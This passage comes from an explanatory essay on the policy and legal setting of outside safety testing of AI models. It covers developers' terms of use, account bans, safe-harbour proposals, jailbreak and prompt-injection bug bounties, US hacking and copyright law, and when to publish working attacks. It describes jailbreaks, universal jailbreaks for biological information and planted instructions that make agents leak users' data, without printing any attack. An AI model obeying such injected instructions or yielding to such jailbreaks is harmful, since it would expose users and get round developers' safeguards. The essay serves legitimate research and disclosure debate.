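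| SpaceXAI (June 2026) | Yes | Official red teams and people with written consent |

None of the five gives a good-faith tester a right to attack a model without permission. A company that approves its own testers can also reject those it expects to be hostile.

For individual users outside Europe, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also ban extracting output automatically. Testing a claim that a failure is rare takes thousands of attempts, which is impractical by hand. Separate business terms cover programmers' access to OpenAI's models.

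Anthropic's rules put a tester who has already found a jailbreak in an awkward position. On the HackerOne page for its security bounty, Anthropic invites people who encounter jailbreaks to email it enough detail for staff to reproduce them. Someone who went looking for a jailbreak without permission would, by reporting it, be admitting to a breach of the usage policy. Anthropic may well welcome the report, but its written promise not to sue covers research under the security bounty's rules, and jailbreaks are outside the bounty's scope.

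### Account bans

Companies sometimes enforce these rules against researchers. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image-generation company, did so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge what the suspended users had done.

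The only case the paper describes is that of Reid Southen, an artist who is also one of its authors. After he reported that Midjourney's images plagiarised existing work, the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspended users got no refund, and their losses could soon reach hundreds of dollars. Blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it difficult to open a new account.

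Enforcement elsewhere was often lax, particularly at OpenAI, which fits Pliny's 2024 account of receiving warnings but no bans. But researchers who couldn't predict how a company would react still changed their plans. Longpre and colleagues observed that most outside testing concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which people could run on their own machines without an account that could be banned. Some researchers might also choose milder subjects than those that worried them most. If so, the terms affect which products and dangers outsiders examine, even when nobody is banned.

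These observations came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had decided to do such research despite the risk. The paper therefore includes no accounts from people who were deterred altogether.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to commit to two safe harbours for good-faith researchers. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue them and would waive terms that forbid their work. The technical one would protect their accounts, with an appeals process and reinstatement for anyone the company had penalised by mistake. Both would cover every output that the usage policy forbids, whereas existing safe harbours mostly covered conventional security faults such as unauthorised access to an account. In return, researchers would stay within the agreed systems, avoid harming users or keeping their data, report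 faults promptly and withhold the details for a set period, usually 90 days.

Criminals might claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, people's conduct would be judged afterwards, and anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose protection. That only helps researchers if someone other than the company judges their conduct. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith, and Anthropic's security bounty still did in May 2026.

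A company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal during an attack. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's own keys and take responsibility for any misuse. They acknowledge that this would fail if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics. The arrangement would also suit professors much better than pseudonymous hobbyists, and hobbyists have made many of the best-known discoveries.

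*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and 33 others, extends the plan. It proposes a standard form for reporting faults, repeats the request for safe harbours and calls for a "Disclosure Coordination Center", according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). The centre would keep a public record of known faults and what developers had done about them.

A shared centre is useful because an attack on one company's model often works on another's. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, notes that many researchers never report the faults they find, while others tell only one developer and leave the rest exposed. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes how the security firm Mindgard got graphic images from Grok with a jailbreak that had already worked on ChatGPT. The prompt was simple and never explicitly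 asked for such content.

### Which companies have acted

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though the limits of that phrase were unclear. As of July 2024, OpenAI promised on its bounty page to give legal protection to research that followed its guidelines. It is unclear how much of that protection remains under the current ban on unsolicited safety testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

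In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can choose to adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* explains that a company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if a third party does. These companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so testers can check for the promise before they begin. But CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI, for example, picks the members of its red-teaming network and decides who gets which work, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

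### What the bounties pay for

Companies pay for some of the attacks they otherwise forbid. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public safety bounty that covers attacks on agents but excludes ordinary jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). In July, it turned a biology bounty for one model into a permanent private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) has a similar aim.

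| Programme | What it pays for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Prompt injections that make a user's agent do harm or leak data, and some other faults | An injection must work at least half the time |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks, $50,000 each | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, model safety | New universal jailbreaks that yield detailed biological information, up to $35,000 each | Application and non-disclosure agreement; no jailbreak published without consent |
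| Anthropic, security | Faults in its infrastructure and code | Publication only after Anthropic's written confirmation |

OpenAI won't pay for jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone can find with a search engine, which partly answers the complaint that jailbreakers are after screenshots. It may reward faults outside its listed categories if they could directly harm users and a distinct step would fix them. The second condition makes sense for ordinary software, but it works against people who report weaknesses that no one yet knows how to repair, which includes much jailbreaking and prompt injection.

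The 50% threshold makes reports easy to confirm, but it excludes attacks that work only occasionally. A planted instruction that works on one agent in a hundred would probably succeed at least once if 100 agents read it. That would be enough for an attacker who can reach many people's agents at once, but a tester who reported the attack wouldn't qualify for payment under that category.

### Whether payment and secrecy weaken independence

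A bounty hunter has more freedom than an employee, but much less than the independent user assumed in the argument. Anthropic chooses the participants and questions in its programme, and has sole discretion over which answers are harmful enough to earn money. Participants receive a free version of the latest model with the same classifiers that ordinary customers face, so they don't have to pay or risk an ordinary account.

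The restrictions on publication are harder to reconcile with the idea of testing as a public check. Participants may disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed, or anything about the models, the questions or the safeguards. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

There is good reason for some of this secrecy. No one should post a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons online, and the list of questions could itself show attackers what they need. But these risks don't justify keeping secret the number of successful attacks, or a method that no longer works on any model.

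The silence matters most when the company makes a public claim. A developer may announce that a bounty found no universal jailbreak, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. If a participant under an agreement like this one believed that a rejected entry had been universal, they couldn't say so publicly. Outsiders would hear only the company's judgement of whether a jailbreak was universal, the point on which Anthropic and its critics later disagreed.

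Anthropic is more open about ordinary software faults. In its security bounty rules, the company says it "fully" supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to coordinate the timing and wait for written confirmation. It sets no deadline for that confirmation, so in practice it can still delay publication. A deadline would help. The jailbreak bounty could also adopt a weaker form of the same rule. After the company has had time to respond, participants could disclose whether their attack worked and on how many questions, but not the method.

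Without rewards, some skilled people would do other work or sell their methods, and a paid finding can still be true. The greater danger is that private bounties draw the best attackers away from public testing. One of Anthropic's stated aims is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through "one central legitimate channel". If that succeeds, the public may learn less about the weaknesses of Anthropic's models, although the company will learn more.

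### The legal risk in the United States

Testers in the United States also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits, and it has no exemption for research. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that a researcher might break this law merely by testing a system in a way its terms prohibited. Federal appeals courts disagreed on this point, so the risk depended on where the case was heard.

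The Supreme Court reduced testers' legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021, when it ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* for a police officer who had used his legitimate access to a database for an improper purpose. According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), the ruling means that people who have some access to a system don't become liable under the act by using it in ways its owner dislikes. The court did not settle whether only technical barriers count as limits on access.

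The legal question for jailbreaking is whether a safeguard counts as a technical barrier or only as a rule. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that it would be a stretch to call rewording a request hacking, because the user hasn't stolen a password or got past a restriction in the code. The model has only answered a question that its creator hoped it would refuse. This argument is persuasive when the safeguard is refusal training, but less certain when it is a classifier, because a lawyer could describe getting past a separate filter as defeating a technical barrier.

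Indirect prompt injection can carry much more legal risk. The 2025 paper quotes one summary that says research is lawful if it uses only the researcher's own devices, public resources, or accounts the researcher has valid credentials for. By this standard, a tester should be safe if she plants an instruction on a web page and sends her own assistant to read it. But if a stranger's assistant reads the page and forwards the stranger's email to her, she has obtained data that nobody authorised her to see.

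Well-meaning testers have been less likely to face prosecution since 2022, when the Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. However, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. A tester who shows that a model gives racist answers, for example, may not have found a "security flaw" in the policy's sense. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI has already described The New York Times's research into its model as hacking, as part of its request that a court dismiss the newspaper's copyright suit.

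Copyright law is a second source of uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption that would let them investigate bias and similar faults in generative AI. In October 2024 the office recommended against it, mainly because the obstacles the researchers described came from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201. The office had a point, because an exemption wouldn't have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. The office did not declare jailbreaking illegal.

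A company's promise not to sue testers doesn't protect them from criminal prosecution. This matters most for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to create in many countries even for a test. Outsiders there can't lawfully check a developer's claim that its image model will refuse to make them. In November 2025 the British government proposed a change to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. This would allow some independent checking, but anyone who created such images without authorisation would still be committing an offence.

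### When to publish a working attack

A tester who finds a working attack can report it privately, publish it after a delay or publish it at once. Private reporting keeps the method away from criminals and makes most sense if the attack is dangerous and difficult to fix. But the tester has no leverage if the company doesn't respond. Most of the developers that Shen and colleagues contacted were slow even to acknowledge their report. Longpre told Stanford HAI that researchers either email faults to developers, who may never deal with them, or shame the company on social media, and that neither ensures a fix.

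A fixed delay before publication gives the company time to act and a reason to do so. Software researchers commonly allow about 90 days. This works well for software because a patch usually removes the fault, so publication then does little harm. An AI developer may block only the wording it has seen, and the published method could then work again with slight rewording. Testers who follow the 90-day custom would therefore do well to try some variations before they publish.

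Immediate publication lets anyone repeat the result, warns other developers whose models share the weakness, and makes the fault hard for the company to deny. It also gives every reader the attack before there is a defence. Mindgard's disclosure of the Grok jailbreak was a compromise. Axios reviewed the prompt, which gave some outside confirmation that it existed, but less assurance than if a second laboratory had run it.

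The right way to disclose a finding depends on what a stranger could do with the text. An extracted system prompt that contradicts a company's public statements endangers nobody, and immediate publication worked well for Grok's instructions. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons is at the other extreme, so a confidential demonstration to a third party is better. For most faults in between, a fixed delay before publication is the best default, provided the deadline doesn't depend on the developer's consent.

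Even when a tester discloses a fault responsibly, customers may be unable to find any record of it. Software faults normally receive a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which security staff consult when they decide whether a product is safe to use. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks and other faults in a model's behaviour, and directs people to separate channels for reporting them. The proposed coordination centre would give customers a place to look up these faults.

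### Regulators and auditors

Governments have begun to gain powers that outside testers lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, Illinois will require audits from 2028.

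With these powers, an official could use a company's records to settle disputes that screenshots can't, such as whether Fable 5 or the older model behind it wrote the answers Pliny posted, how many attacks failed before one succeeded, and whether anyone used the method before the repair. The Commission can also force a company to respond. The case for adversarial users assumed that companies would respond, and this was its weakest premise. Even the export-control directive against Fable 5, whose evidence was disputed, led to a new classifier within weeks.

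Formal checks are slower and narrower. An official inquiry needs a reason to begin, and an audit describes a product at one time, but a company can change a system prompt overnight, as happened with Grok. Users noticed that change because thousands of them were talking to the bot, most without meaning to test it. Outsiders can also ask about subjects the law doesn't mention, in languages the inspectors don't speak, and publish the answers the same day. Auditors may have their own conflicts of interest. If the developer chooses and pays them, they are in much the same position as the contractors in China whose managers told them when to stop.

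Regulators would learn more from outside testers if they could receive reports directly and if the people who sent them were safe from bans and lawsuits. So far the major developers decide for themselves how much protection to give. Governments can also influence developers without new powers, because they are large customers. Johnson notes that the 2025 paper urges governments to favour AI systems that third parties have evaluated when buying, which would give developers a commercial reason to grant outsiders access.
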